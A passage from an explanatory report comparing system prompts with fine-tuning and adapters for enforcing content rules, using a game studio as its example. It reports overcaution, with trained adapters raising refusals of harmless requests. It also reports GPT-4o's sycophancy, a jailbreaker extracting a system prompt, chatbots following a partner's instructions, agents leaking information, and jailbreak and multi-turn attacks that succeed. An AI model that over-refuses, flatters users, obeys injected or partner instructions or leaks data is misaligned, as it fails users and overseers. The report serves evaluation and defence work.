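| Medical, Qwen2.5 7B | 58.9 | 63.8 | 11.8 | 62.5 | 61.8 | 7.6 |
| FrozenLake game, Qwen3 4B | 63.8 | 52.6 | 41.2 | 69.5 | 65.4 | 19.7 |
| FrozenLake game, Qwen3 1.7B | 73.4 | 86.5 | 5.6 | 74.5 | 70.1 | 13.3 |

The medical figures measure harm more reliably because the model always chose its most probable token there. In the games it sampled tokens at random, so it would have lost some previously won games by chance even if the prompt had no effect.

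Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the loss, which compares the teacher only with the student that lacks the prompt. Training also changes how the student behaves with the prompt, but nothing in the loss keeps that behaviour good. Their remedy, no-context anchoring, adds a term for it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, p)\big)$$

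The bar over the first θ means training treats the answer without the prompt as a fixed target and moves only the prompted answer towards it. The weight β was 0.5 in most configurations. The added term also limits how much the prompt can change the outcome. If the average divergence is *D*, the probability of a correct answer can change by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$ on average, so an average divergence of 0.02 allows a change of at most ten percentage points.

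The remedy reduced harm in 12 of the 14 configurations, with an average reduction of 7.2 points across all 14. It usually also improved accuracy without the prompt. It backfired for the small FrozenLake student in the last row of the table. That student still gained a lot from the prompt, and anchoring removed that gain. Wang and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so some of the smaller differences may not replicate.

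Bhargava and colleagues had found the opposite two years earlier. When they gave their distilled models the original prompt again, the models often did better than the original model did with the same prompt. They trained adapters on text generated by the teacher, while Wang and colleagues retrained all the weights on text generated by the student. The two studies also used different prompts. Nobody has isolated which of these differences matters, so a developer has to test the finished model both with and without the prompt.

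### When the requirement changes after all

Wang and colleagues showed that a model trained with their remedy can remain stable when it receives its original prompt again, but they didn't test a revised prompt. If the studio decides to allow scraped knees, the new prompt will differ from the old one by a single sentence. A model that has learned to behave the same with and without the old prompt might ignore that sentence, or it might follow it correctly.

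The older game's rules would be a harder test, because they allow what the training discouraged. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) warns that a prompt may be too weak to override a model's trained tendencies, and one-sided training may make a model harder to steer in general.

Two overlapping teams, using different methods, have tested what happens when the rules change after this kind of training. In *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model that takes images and text to follow complicated policies, such as a decision tree about what a picture contains. When they trained the model with the policy in the prompt and then removed the policy, its answers were almost random. They therefore used reinforcement learning on a mixture of answers that the model wrote with and without the policy, treating all of them as answers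 to the request alone. The resulting model also handled updated policies better than their baselines did.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, trained text-based agents on business rules and then tested them on policies that replaced or overrode those rules. Their method, which adds paraphrases, questions and simulated cases to the training data, did better on these tests than ordinary fine-tuning. Both results suggest that how a developer trains a policy into a model affects how well the model performs when the policy changes. But they concern procedures with checkable outcomes rather than judgements about gore, so the studio would still have to test a revised page on its own distilled model.

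Liu and colleagues also gave each policy a short identifier, which stays in the prompt to indicate which trained policy the model should apply. The studio could distil both games' rules into one model this way and send only the name of the game. Snell and colleagues had similarly used numbered labels for four tasks, then distilled again to change what the labels meant. When the new training data paired every label with every kind of input, the model did the right task 70% of the time with the right label and only 16% with a wrong one. When each label appeared only with its own task's inputs, those figures were 68% and 61%, because the model had learned to recognize the input and largely ignore the label. The studio would therefore need to include the same troll fights under both games' names in its training data.

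Distilling a new rule on top of an old one has risks. Bhargava and colleagues trained two contradictory statements into a model, that Joe Biden was staying in the presidential race and that he was dropping out, and the resulting model differed depending on the order. *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' performance can decline over repeated rounds of training on lessons from their own experience.

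A developer can avoid most of this by keeping the original weights. When the studio allows scraped knees, it would switch the children's game back to the undistilled model with the revised page in the prompt. If the distillation was trained as an adapter, the studio only has to unload it. Once the new rule has settled, the studio would distil again from the original weights. It therefore never has to run the distilled model with a prompt that contradicts its training, but it has to pay for the long prompt again until the new distillation is ready.

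### Turning a prompt directly into a weight edit

Distillation still needs a training run. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, calculate the change to the weights instead. A model processes text in a stack of layers, and in each layer a step called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, including those of the prompt. The method runs the model on the same examples with and without the instruction and records how the output of that step, *A*, differs. For *n* examples, the average difference is

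$$\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[A(p, x_i) - A(x_i)\big]$$

The method adds this average to the layer's constants. It also uses least squares, the usual technique for fitting a line to data, to find the change in the layer's weights that best reproduces the rest of the instruction's effect. It repeats this for each layer.

With Gemma 3 1B, a very small model from Google, ten examples were enough to replace an instruction to add or multiply a list of numbers, with no loss of accuracy. When an edit to the model replaced an instruction to rewrite abusive comments politely, 6.2% of the comments remained toxic, compared with 6.7% with the instruction. But the edited model kept less of the original meaning, scoring 62.2 for similarity to reference rewrites, compared with 68.1 for the prompted model. Accuracy at naming the capitals of countries fell from 79.0% with the instruction to 47.6%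 with the edit. Edits that taught the model new facts also worked much less well when questions were worded differently from the examples.

These instructions are short and simple, and Mazzawi and colleagues didn't test a page of detailed rules or a later prompt that contradicts the edit. Later fine-tuning may also undo the edit's effect. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) studied a related kind of edit, which builds a push towards some behaviour into the weights, and found that the edit stayed in the weights after routine fine-tuning even in runs where the old behaviour came back. A developer who uses such edits should therefore test the behaviour again after any further training, rather than only check that the edit is still there.

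## How quickly and cheaply each approach can be changed

When the studio decides to allow scraped knees in the children's game, somebody has to rewrite a rule with either approach. If the rule is in the prompt, the studio then tests the new wording and deploys it. Fine-tuning adds work before testing, because the studio also has to make new examples, filter them and train the model on them.

A model trained to follow whatever its prompt contains needs only the quick version, while a distilled model needs the slow one.

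### The steps in one change

| Step | Rule in the prompt | Rule in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the rule | Yes | Yes |
| Make and filter examples | Only the few in the prompt, if any | Hundreds or thousands |
| Train | No | Yes |
| Test | Yes | Yes |
| Deploy | New text | New weights or a new adapter |

Training is now one of the easier steps. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes a procedure in which a developer uploads a file of examples, picks a model, keeps the default settings and starts the job. Google recommends at least 100 to 500 examples, and its service can score the tuned model automatically when training ends. Runs can also be short, such as the half-hour runs in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study of AI research agents.

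Updating the examples takes more care because the studio has to replace the old scenes that avoided scraped knees and check that the new ones aren't gory. Prompting takes similar work if the studio searches for its prompt automatically, though GEPA, one such search method, needed about a sixth as many scored runs as reinforcement learning.

Testing may well take longest, and it costs about the same with either approach because the number of test scenes needed doesn't depend on where the rule is. To be 95% sure that the assistant breaks the new rule in fewer than 1% of scenes, the studio needs 299 test scenes without a violation, because an assistant that broke the rule 1% of the time would have just under a 5% chance (0.99²⁹⁹) of passing. For a limit of one scene in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 scenes without a violation. A language model can judge most of the scenes, but a person still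 has to decide what counts as a scraped knee and what counts as an injury.

Fine-tuning does call for wider tests, though, because its side effects can turn up in any conversation, as OpenAI's goblins did.

### When a training cycle pays for itself

A prompt costs little to change but adds something to the price of every call, while training costs more up front and can remove that addition. Let *L* be the length of the prompt in tokens, *c* the price of reading one of those tokens, and *F* the extra cost of a training cycle compared with a prompt edit. Training breaks even after

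$$N^* = \frac{F}{L\,c}$$

calls. Providers charge much less for text that they have recently processed and kept in a cache, so *c* is usually the cached price.

For example, a 2,000-token prompt costs $0.0006 per call at $0.30 per million cached tokens. If a training cycle costs $3,000, the studio has to make five million calls before the next rule change to recover that money from what it saves on the prompt. Twenty scriptwriters who each send 100 requests a day make 40,000 calls in a month of 20 working days, so they would need more than ten years.

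The results below are for the same prompt and $3,000, at the prices OpenAI listed in November 2026 and the price on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page.

| Model | Cached input, per million tokens | Cost of the prompt per call | Calls to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $1.00 | $0.002 | 1.5 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.20 | $0.0004 | 7.5 million |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.10 | $0.0002 | 15 million |
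| GPT-6.1 Terra | $0.05 | $0.0001 | 30 million |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.01 | $0.00002 | 150 million |

These figures show how little a long prompt now costs. But customers can't choose between prompting and fine-tuning for the OpenAI models in the table, because none of them are on OpenAI's fine-tuning price list.

Which approach is cheaper depends on how many calls a product makes per rule change. If it makes *V* calls a month and its rules change *k* times a month, the prompt costs *VLc* and training costs *kF*, so training is cheaper only if *V*/*k* is greater than *N\**. Suppose the studio releases a game character that answers players directly and gets ten million calls a month. At the illustrative price of $0.30, the prompt costs $6,000 a month. Training costs $3,000 a month if the rules change once, the same $6,000 if they change twice, and about $13,000 if they change weekly.

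Caching saves this much only when calls are frequent. For GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI charges $2.50 per million tokens to write text into a cache for half an hour, so sending a prompt that has dropped out of the cache costs $0.005, 25 times the usual amount. At that price, the break-even point would fall to 600,000 calls, but a product that gets one request every half hour would take 34 years to reach it.

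A tuned model can also cost more to run. OpenAI charges $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, while the price tracker UsagePricing listed the ordinary version at $2 and $8 in March 2026. If *s* is the surcharge on an average call, the formula becomes

$$N^* = \frac{F}{L\,c - s}$$

A 1,000-token scene costs $0.004 more from the tuned GPT-4.1 than from the ordinary model. A 2,000-token prompt to the ordinary model also costs $0.004 without a cache, and less with one. With a cache, the tuned model's surcharge is therefore more than the studio saves by dropping the prompt, so the studio never recovers the cost of training, however many calls it makes.

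The largest uncertainty is *F*. OpenAI charges $25 per million tokens to fine-tune GPT-4.1, so training on 500 scenes of 1,000 tokens three times would cost $37.50. Most of the $3,000 would go to making examples, checking them and running the wider tests. If using AI agents for that work cut *F* to $300, the five million calls in the first example would fall to 500,000.

Prices for running models are falling too, which favors prompting. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). If the cached price falls by the same share, the break-even point for fine-tuning becomes five times as high, and a training run that was worth paying for in June may no longer be in August.

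For most products with changing rules, saving prompt tokens is therefore a weak reason to train. Google Cloud recommends tuning for two better reasons: prompts don't produce the wanted result consistently enough, or people find the behaviour hard to put into words. A studio might have either reason long before it reaches five million calls.

### How OpenAI undid the flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It monitored usage for two days, knew by Sunday that something was wrong, and changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because the company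 wanted to avoid causing new faults.

Willison (2025) published the text of that edit in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, after a well-known jailbreaker extracted it from the model. The old prompt told ChatGPT to adapt to the user's tone and match their "vibe", while the new one told it to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI at first blamed the old system message and called the new one an antidote. Willison later added a correction, after OpenAI confirmed that the "vibe" phrase had not caused the problem and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround.

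OpenAI attributes the model's flattery to the combined effect of several changes to training. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI said the new prompt reduced much of the harm, but the company still replaced the weights. It published no comparison of the model's behavior under the old and new prompts, so outsiders cannot tell how much the edit achieved. Three months later, OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that system prompts are easy to modify but "have a more limited impact on model outputs" than changes in training.

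Restoring the old model was quick because OpenAI already had it and didn't need to make examples or train anything. Doing so presumably lost whatever else the update had improved, such as its use of newer data. A lasting fix through training came with GPT-5 on August 7, more than three months after the prompt edit. OpenAI scored the model's answers for flattery and used the scores as a reward. On a fixed set of test conversations, GPT-5's main chat model got a flattery score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests with real users, flattery was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so this training may not explain the whole drop. The three months were also spent on the whole model, so they don't show how long a fix for flattery alone would have taken.

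Better testing could have prevented the episode. Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts try the model by hand, checked its safety and showed it to a small number of users. The automated results looked good and the users liked the model. Some of the experts thought it felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery, and the company went ahead. A company that had put the same fault into a system prompt would also have needed a test for flattery to catch it.

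The studio can copy one part of this at low cost by keeping the previous weights or adapter ready to load. It can then undo a bad training run within a day, and use a prompt edit to limit the damage until then.

### Filters that read the rules and filters that learn them

A content filter is a separate model that decides whether a request or an answer breaks a policy. Some filters are given the policy in a prompt each time they run, while others have learned it from training examples. Filters allow the closest comparison between prompting and training, because both kinds do the same job and researchers can score them against the same labels.

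OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion weights, that read a developer's policy and apply it to a piece of content. The model reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict, and the developer can read that reasoning. To change the policy, the developer edits the text. A traditional filter is instead trained on thousands of labelled examples without being given the policy that the labellers followed, so changing the policy requires new labels and retraining.

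OpenAI developed the approach for its own tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. When OpenAI releases a new model, it often starts with a strict policy and relaxes it as it learns how people use the model. It can make these changes faster than it could retrain a filter, though it doesn't say how long they take.

The usual measure of a filter's accuracy is the F1 score. It combines precision *P*, the share of flagged items that really break the policy, with recall *R*, the share of real violations that the filter flags:

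$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A filter that caught 90 of the studio's 100 bad scenes but also flagged 30 good ones would have a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.82.

OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 0.829 on the company's 2022 moderation test. The gpt-oss models from which OpenAI made them scored 0.804 and 0.787, and the much larger GPT-5-thinking scored 0.798. On ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot requests, the two safeguard models scored 0.793 and 0.799, slightly below GPT-5-thinking's 0.810. So even a filter that reads its rules gains a few points from training to apply them.

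OpenAI says a filter trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than one that reasons from the policy, and it recommends taking the time to train one for the more complex risks. Reasoning about every item is also slow and takes a lot of computation. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of OpenAI's total computation. In areas such as biology and self-harm, the company therefore runs small trained filters first and has its reasoning model, Safety Reasoner, check only the content they flag.

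In a more controlled comparison at NVIDIA, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025, *Safety Through Reasoning*) trained several filters from the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a public safety dataset. Some were trained to give only a verdict, and others to reason first, using explanations that a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, had written for each label. The researchers then tested the filters on ordinary safety benchmarks and on custom policies that were not used in training, including a ban on tax advice and the realistic policies from CoSA. The scores are average F1.

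| Filter | Ordinary benchmarks | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B without filter training | 0.774 | 0.788 |
| WildGuard, an earlier trained filter | 0.832 | 0.688 |
| Llama trained to give a verdict | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Llama trained to reason first | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| The same, with only 500 examples | 0.828 | 0.864 |
| The same, with one sentence of reasoning | 0.841 | 0.854 |

WildGuard did well on the kind of content it was trained on, but under new policies it did worse than a Llama model with no filter training. The comparison isn't quite fair because WildGuard uses a different underlying model. The verdict-only Llama, trained on the same dataset, did much better under new policies, so training on fixed labels evidently doesn't have to make a filter bad at applying new rules. Still, reasoning improved scores by only 0.009 on the ordinary benchmarks and by 0.033 on custom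 policies, so it helped more where the rules had changed.

The explanations averaged about 300 tokens, but Sreedhar and colleagues found that a single sentence of about 15 tokens worked just as well on the ordinary benchmarks. Under custom policies, however, the short version kept only about a quarter of the full explanations' advantage over the verdict-only filter, so a developer whose rules keep changing would be unwise to shorten them to save money. The result for 500 examples suggests that a small studio could teach a filter to read policies with little data, and it would have to do so only once.

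Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, also from 2025, are filters trained on synthetic examples of permitted and forbidden content, which a language model generates from a written policy. When the policy changes, a person still edits only the text, but the developer then has to regenerate the examples and retrain the filter. The method is a small-scale version of training requirements into a model with synthetic data and has the same delay, although a filter has only one task to learn.

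A filter that reads its policy from a prompt can be convenient to update. In March 2026, OpenAI released policies on risks to teenagers as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026), so a developer who already runs that filter can add them without training anything.

A studio could do the same with its two pages of rules. But a filter can only stop a scene, so the assistant has to write another one, and if the assistant often breaks the rule, the studio pays for many scenes that nobody sees. Filters are also much better for tightening a rule than for relaxing it. Once the filter's policy allows scraped knees, the filter will let them through, but an assistant that learned to avoid them still won't write any.

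### Adapters that a developer can update separately

Retraining a small part of the system is a compromise between editing a prompt and retraining the whole model. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, a paper from Apple, describes attaching a small network to a model and training only that network. It runs alongside the main model and reads the numbers computed in each layer without changing them, so it can reuse much of what the main model has already computed about a text.

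As a filter, such an adapter added less than 1% to the computation, whereas a separate filter as large as the main model added 100%. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a filter gives a randomly chosen bad item a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. With Qwen2.5 7B as the main model, the best adapter scored 0.93 on both unsafe requests and unsafe answers, while the full-size filter scored 0.90 and 0.91. On the hardest task, spotting made-up statements in summaries, the adapter and the full-size filter both scored 0.88, while a separate filter as small as the adapter scored only 0.61. With Mistral and Gemma as the main models, the full-size filter scored slightly higher than the adapter.

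A second adapter can change what the model writes. Before it chooses a token, a language model gives every candidate a raw score. Write $z_b$ for the main model's scores and $z_a$ for the adapter's. The combined system chooses its next token from

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big[\lambda z_b + (1-\lambda)\, z_a\big]$$

where softmax turns scores into probabilities. At λ = 1 the adapter has no effect, and lower values give it more. The filter adapter can set λ for each request, so that the safety adapter is active only when a request looks dangerous. This raised the model's score on StrongREJECT, a test with harmful requests, by 93%, while the model kept 98% of its performance on ordinary conversation.

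A developer whose rules change benefits because most of the system stays the same. When the filter adapter doesn't intervene in a request, the unchanged main model answers it, so the studio could focus its tests on requests where the safety adapter is active. It would still need new labelled scenes and a training run for each new rule, because these adapters learn a policy from examples rather than from its written text. It would also need access to the model's inner layers, which requires open weights or the provider's cooperation.

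### Which models a customer can still train

Customers of some of the largest providers are losing the option to fine-tune. OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to new organizations on May 7, 2026. In July, it shut out organizations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. The models on its November fine-tuning price list are GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, both from 2025.

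Fine-tuned models stop working when their base models are retired. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, three months after it gave notice, and their fine-tuned versions will shut down on the same schedule. A studio with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 would have to fine-tune another model, even if none of its rules had changed. Studios that rely on prompts also have to switch models, but they can copy their prompts over and test them. In effect, each retirement adds one change to *k* in the break-even calculation, and that change is far more expensive for studios that fine-tuned.

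Anthropic offers no fine-tuning through its own API, according to Shankaran, founder of the software company CallSphere. The one exception Shankaran knows of is Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024 that customers can tune through Amazon's Bedrock service. AWS's documentation also lists several of Amazon's own Nova models as tunable on Bedrock.

Google still tunes Gemini models for its customers. The worked example in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash, a recent model that predates the Gemini 4 series.

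Open models are the safest choice for a studio that wants to train. Bedrock has offered reinforcement fine-tuning for gpt-oss and Qwen since February 2026, according to an AWS announcement. Google Cloud can train either an adapter or all the weights of open models such as Llama 3.1. Its *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* says that training an adapter costs less and needs less data, but that training all the weights may work better. A studio can also download its own copy of an open model, which nobody can retire.

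Developers who want the strongest closed models therefore mostly have to put their requirements in the prompt, perhaps with a filter around the model, and rely on the provider's training for everything else.

### The comparison that nobody has run

None of this evidence directly measures the time and money each approach needs to reach the same compliance after the same change. OpenAI's prompt edit was faster than its trained fix, but the results differed. The NVIDIA filters had the same job and labels, but Sreedhar and colleagues tested them under new policies without retraining any of them for those policies. The break-even formula assumes that the trained and prompted models behave equally well.

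The experiment would not be hard to set up. Researchers could take an open model and one of CoSA's page-long policies, bring a prompted version and a trained version to the same violation rate, and then change one sentence of the policy. They should test both a stricter rule and a more relaxed one. Each version would have to get back below, say, 1% violations on requests that neither had seen, without refusing more of the permitted ones. The researchers would record working hours, waiting time and computing costs, including failed attempts, since a prompt that needs thirty rewrites may not be cheaper than one training run. The low cost of each prompt edit would hardly matter if the prompted version never got below 1%.

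## Whether prompted requirements hold in long conversations and under pressure

An assistant may follow a rule in its first answer but break it by its fiftieth. A scriptwriter might work in one conversation all afternoon, with the rules for the children's game at the top and a hundred scenes after them. If the studio also releases a character that talks to players, some players will try to get it to produce gory content.

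Defenders of training expect prompted requirements to fail in long conversations and under pressure, because a prompt is text that competes with all the text after it, whereas a model uses its fine-tuned weights to compute every token. Defenders of prompting reply that developers can repeat the prompt wherever it is needed, and that providers can train models to prioritize the system prompt over user messages.

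### How a system prompt can fade

When a language model computes the next token, each of its attention steps gives every earlier token a weight, and these weights add up to 1. The system prompt's share is

$$a(t) = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{prompt}} \alpha_{t,i}$$

where $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight on token *i* when the model computes token *t*. If the model spread its attention evenly, a 2,000-token page of rules would get half of it in a 4,000-token conversation and 2% in a 100,000-token one.

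In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the share of attention that a small Llama 2 model gave to its system prompt. The share stayed nearly constant while the model wrote an answer, then fell sharply between turns, so the growing amount of text alone does not explain the decline. The team also had pairs of chatbots talk to each other under different system prompts, such as "always reply in French". Within eight rounds, Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 drifted noticeably from their instructions, and the Llama chatbot began to follow its partner's instructions.

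Attention to the prompt and adherence to it declined together, which doesn't prove that one caused the other. Li and colleagues therefore raised the prompt's share of attention from *a* to $a^k$, with *k* below 1. With *k* = 0.5, for example, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model then followed its prompt better but lost some accuracy on a general knowledge test. This fits the idea that fading attention causes the drift, though extra attention to the prompt might help whatever the cause.

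### A direct comparison on small models

In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) compared prompting and training on the same model. They adapted the data method of *Teaching Claude Why* and had Claude Opus 5 write roughly 18,000 documents based on Claude's constitution. Most were stories about an AI that behaves well, and the rest were conversations in which a user asks for advice on a dilemma. None of the documents contained a harmful request. A second set, of the same size and made in nearly the same way, was based on an invented handbook on careful work. It covered topics such as gardening and home repair but not ethics.

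The researchers trained one LoRA adapter on each set, using the base version of Qwen3.5 4B. A LoRA stores its change to a block of weights *W* as the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*. With C for the constitution and K for the control handbook, the weights become

$$W' = W + \alpha\,(B_C A_C - B_K A_K)$$

The subtraction is meant to remove whatever the two sets have in common, such as their prose style. If the constitution adapter raises some weight by 0.05 and the control adapter raises it by 0.02, the difference adapter raises it by 0.03. α sets the strength and is normally 1. The finished adapter was applied to the chat version of the model without further training.

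Lowet and Kurzeja tested the adapters against two system prompts, a short safety instruction and a 7,700-token abridgement of the constitution. The table gives percentages, and the adapter figures are averages over three training runs.

| | No defence | Safety prompt | Constitution prompt | Constitution LoRA | Difference LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful requests that succeeded | 35 | 13 | 12 | 3 | 4 |
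| Harmful goals reached when an attacker kept revising one request | 44 | 26 | 19 | 19 | 3 |
| Harmful goals reached over many turns | 97 | 93 | 95 | 83 | 67 |
| Leaks of embarrassing information by an agent | 39 | 41 | 21 | 2 | 3 |
| Harmless requests refused | 5 | 10 | 13 | 22 | 24 |
| Coding tasks solved | 46 | 44 | 45 | 21 | 25 |
| Tool tasks handled correctly | 78 | 77 | 72 | 61 | 64 |

The prompts worked well on short, single requests. The LoRAs did somewhat better on average, but a second kind of difference adapter, which adds a learned adjustment to the model's activations at every token, only matched the prompts.

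The researchers inserted up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book about horses between the system prompt and the harmful request. As this padding grew, the prompts protected the model less, and eventually it did worse with them than without them. The adapters remained effective at every length. Fading attention can explain only part of the prompts' decline, because a prompt that the model had stopped attending to should leave it no worse than an unprompted model. The safety prompt also told the model to help fully and without hedging when a request is safe. This instruction may have backfired, but the experiment can't show whether it did.

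In the multi-turn tests, an attacking model worked towards a harmful goal over a long exchange. The better prompt improved the defence by 4 percentage points, the adapters trained on the constitution alone by about 15, and the difference adapters by about 30. About two thirds of the attacks still succeeded against the difference adapters, so they are not enough as the only safeguard.

The adapters had other drawbacks. Averaged over two tests of harmless requests, the difference adapters raised refusals by 10 to 18 points, and one of the three LoRAs raised them from 5% to about 40% on the test in the table. The difference LoRA cut the model's coding score by nearly half, while the second kind of adapter lowered it by about 8 points. The adapters' gains in the multi-turn tests don't seem to come only from making the model refuse more, because a simpler method that pushes a model towards refusal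 caused a similar rise in refusals of harmless requests but gained only about 8 points in the multi-turn tests.

The leak figures need a similar check, because a leak counted only if the model made a working tool call, and the adapters made the model worse at using tools. This may matter a good deal for the second kind of adapter, since its control version, trained without any ethics, lost 33 points of tool use and cut leaks by about 24 points. The control LoRA lost about 10 points of tool use but leaked as often as before, so worse tool use doesn't explain the LoRA result.

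None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, and the effects were smaller and more variable in the three other model families that Lowet and Kurzeja tried. The models were also only required to behave well in general, which the chat models had already learned to some extent. A rule that bans severed limbs but allows blood is much narrower, and an adapter trained on stories about a well-behaved AI would be unlikely to make that distinction.

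Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for personality in an earlier study, *Open Character Training*. They gave three small models eleven personas, including sarcastic, poetic and loving ones, both by prompting and by training. They then told the models to drop any role-play and checked whether a classifier could still recognize the persona. The prompted personas often reverted to an ordinary helpful assistant, while the trained ones held best on average. However, dropping a role on request is sometimes correct, since few developers would want a sarcastic assistant to stay sarcastic when a grieving user asks it to stop.

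### Putting the rule back near the request

Lowet and Kurzeja placed the system prompt only before the padding. The simplest defence of prompting is that a developer who knows that prompts fade would repeat the rule after the padding. In experiments by Li and colleagues, inserting the system prompt again before user messages worked especially well in later turns. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off, and that reminders lowered the level at which it settled. Software for AI agents has adopted the idea. For example, the system in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) repeats the key facts of a task after the latest observation, before every call to the model.

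In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a reminder helps in real work. They copied the conversation at various points in 57 long coding-agent sessions and asked the model in each copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it resembled the model's usual reserved manner. For comparison, the same model also answered after filler text of equal length. In one session of 1,242 turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real conversation than after the filler, though rounding slightly affects borderline cases.

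Reminders reversed most of the drop in score. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 1.54 without one and 2.91 after a short exchange that restated how an assistant should answer. It scored 2.99 when the instruction appeared both before the session and directly before the question. Unrelated exchanges of the same shape raised the score to between 1.90 and 2.16, so any interruption helped a little. The successful reminder stated outright that the assistant has no preferences, which nearly dictated the answers. The studio would do much the same by restating its ban on injuries before each scene. A one-sentence reminder adds few tokens, but repeating the full 2,000-token page before each of a hundred requests would add 200,000.

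These results also weaken the argument for training. The models' reserved manner came from training, yet it shifted when a real conversation preceded the question. The weights act at every token, but their effect depends on the whole conversation, so trained behaviour can drift too. The drift was present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly as the conversation grew longer, which doesn't look like a gradual loss of attention.

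### Training models to rank instructions by source

Distance is only half of the problem, because a user may also argue against the rule. Providers can prepare for this with instruction hierarchy training, which Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the hierarchy as a procedure. Start with all possible answers, $R_0$, and go down the ranks from system to developer, user and tool output. If $S_i$ is the set of answers that source *i* would accept, the answers that remain after its turn are

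$$R_i = R_{i-1} \cap S_i$$

unless that would leave none, in which case $R_i$ stays the same as $R_{i-1}$.

Suppose the studio's prompt allows only scenes without injuries. If a player asks for the fight in rhyme, the model can satisfy both by writing a rhyming scene without injuries. But no scene can satisfy both the prompt and a player who asks for a severed arm, so the model ignores that demand.

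In early tests, models often failed to follow the instruction that should have taken priority. *Control Illusion* (2025) gave six models conflicting system and user instructions. GPT-4o followed the correct one in about 41% of cases on average, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so in about 16%. The models followed an instruction given alone 75% to 91% of the time.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini with reinforcement learning on simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret or including a certain word. A second model kept writing new messages to make it break the higher-ranked instruction, and a short program checked each answer. Across 16 benchmarks, the share of conflicts between instructions that the model resolved correctly rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human attackers who adapted to its answers, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe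 behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, even though the training tasks were all easier to judge than a safety policy. However, the model's win rate in ordinary chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

This reply depends on fine-tuning, but as with CoSA, the provider does it once and the studio can still change its rules in the prompt. However, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that models with such training can still give the user's request too much weight, and *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that models learn fewer than five fixed ranks. A studio whose owner, game director and lead writer all set rules might need more. A model can rank its instructions perfectly and still fail to follow one from 60,000 tokens earlier, so good results on conflicting instructions are weak evidence that a model will keep to its instructions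 in long conversations.

### How well recent models hold up

In 2026 tests, models still had difficulty following instructions in long conversations, though how much depended heavily on the type of rule. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested models in 50-turn conversations, and by the end most followed fewer than 60% of their instructions. The two best, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and a large Qwen3 model, stayed above 70% but dropped by 9 and 13 points. Every instruction in force had appeared within the previous 15 turns, so the failures were not caused by the text becoming too long for the models.

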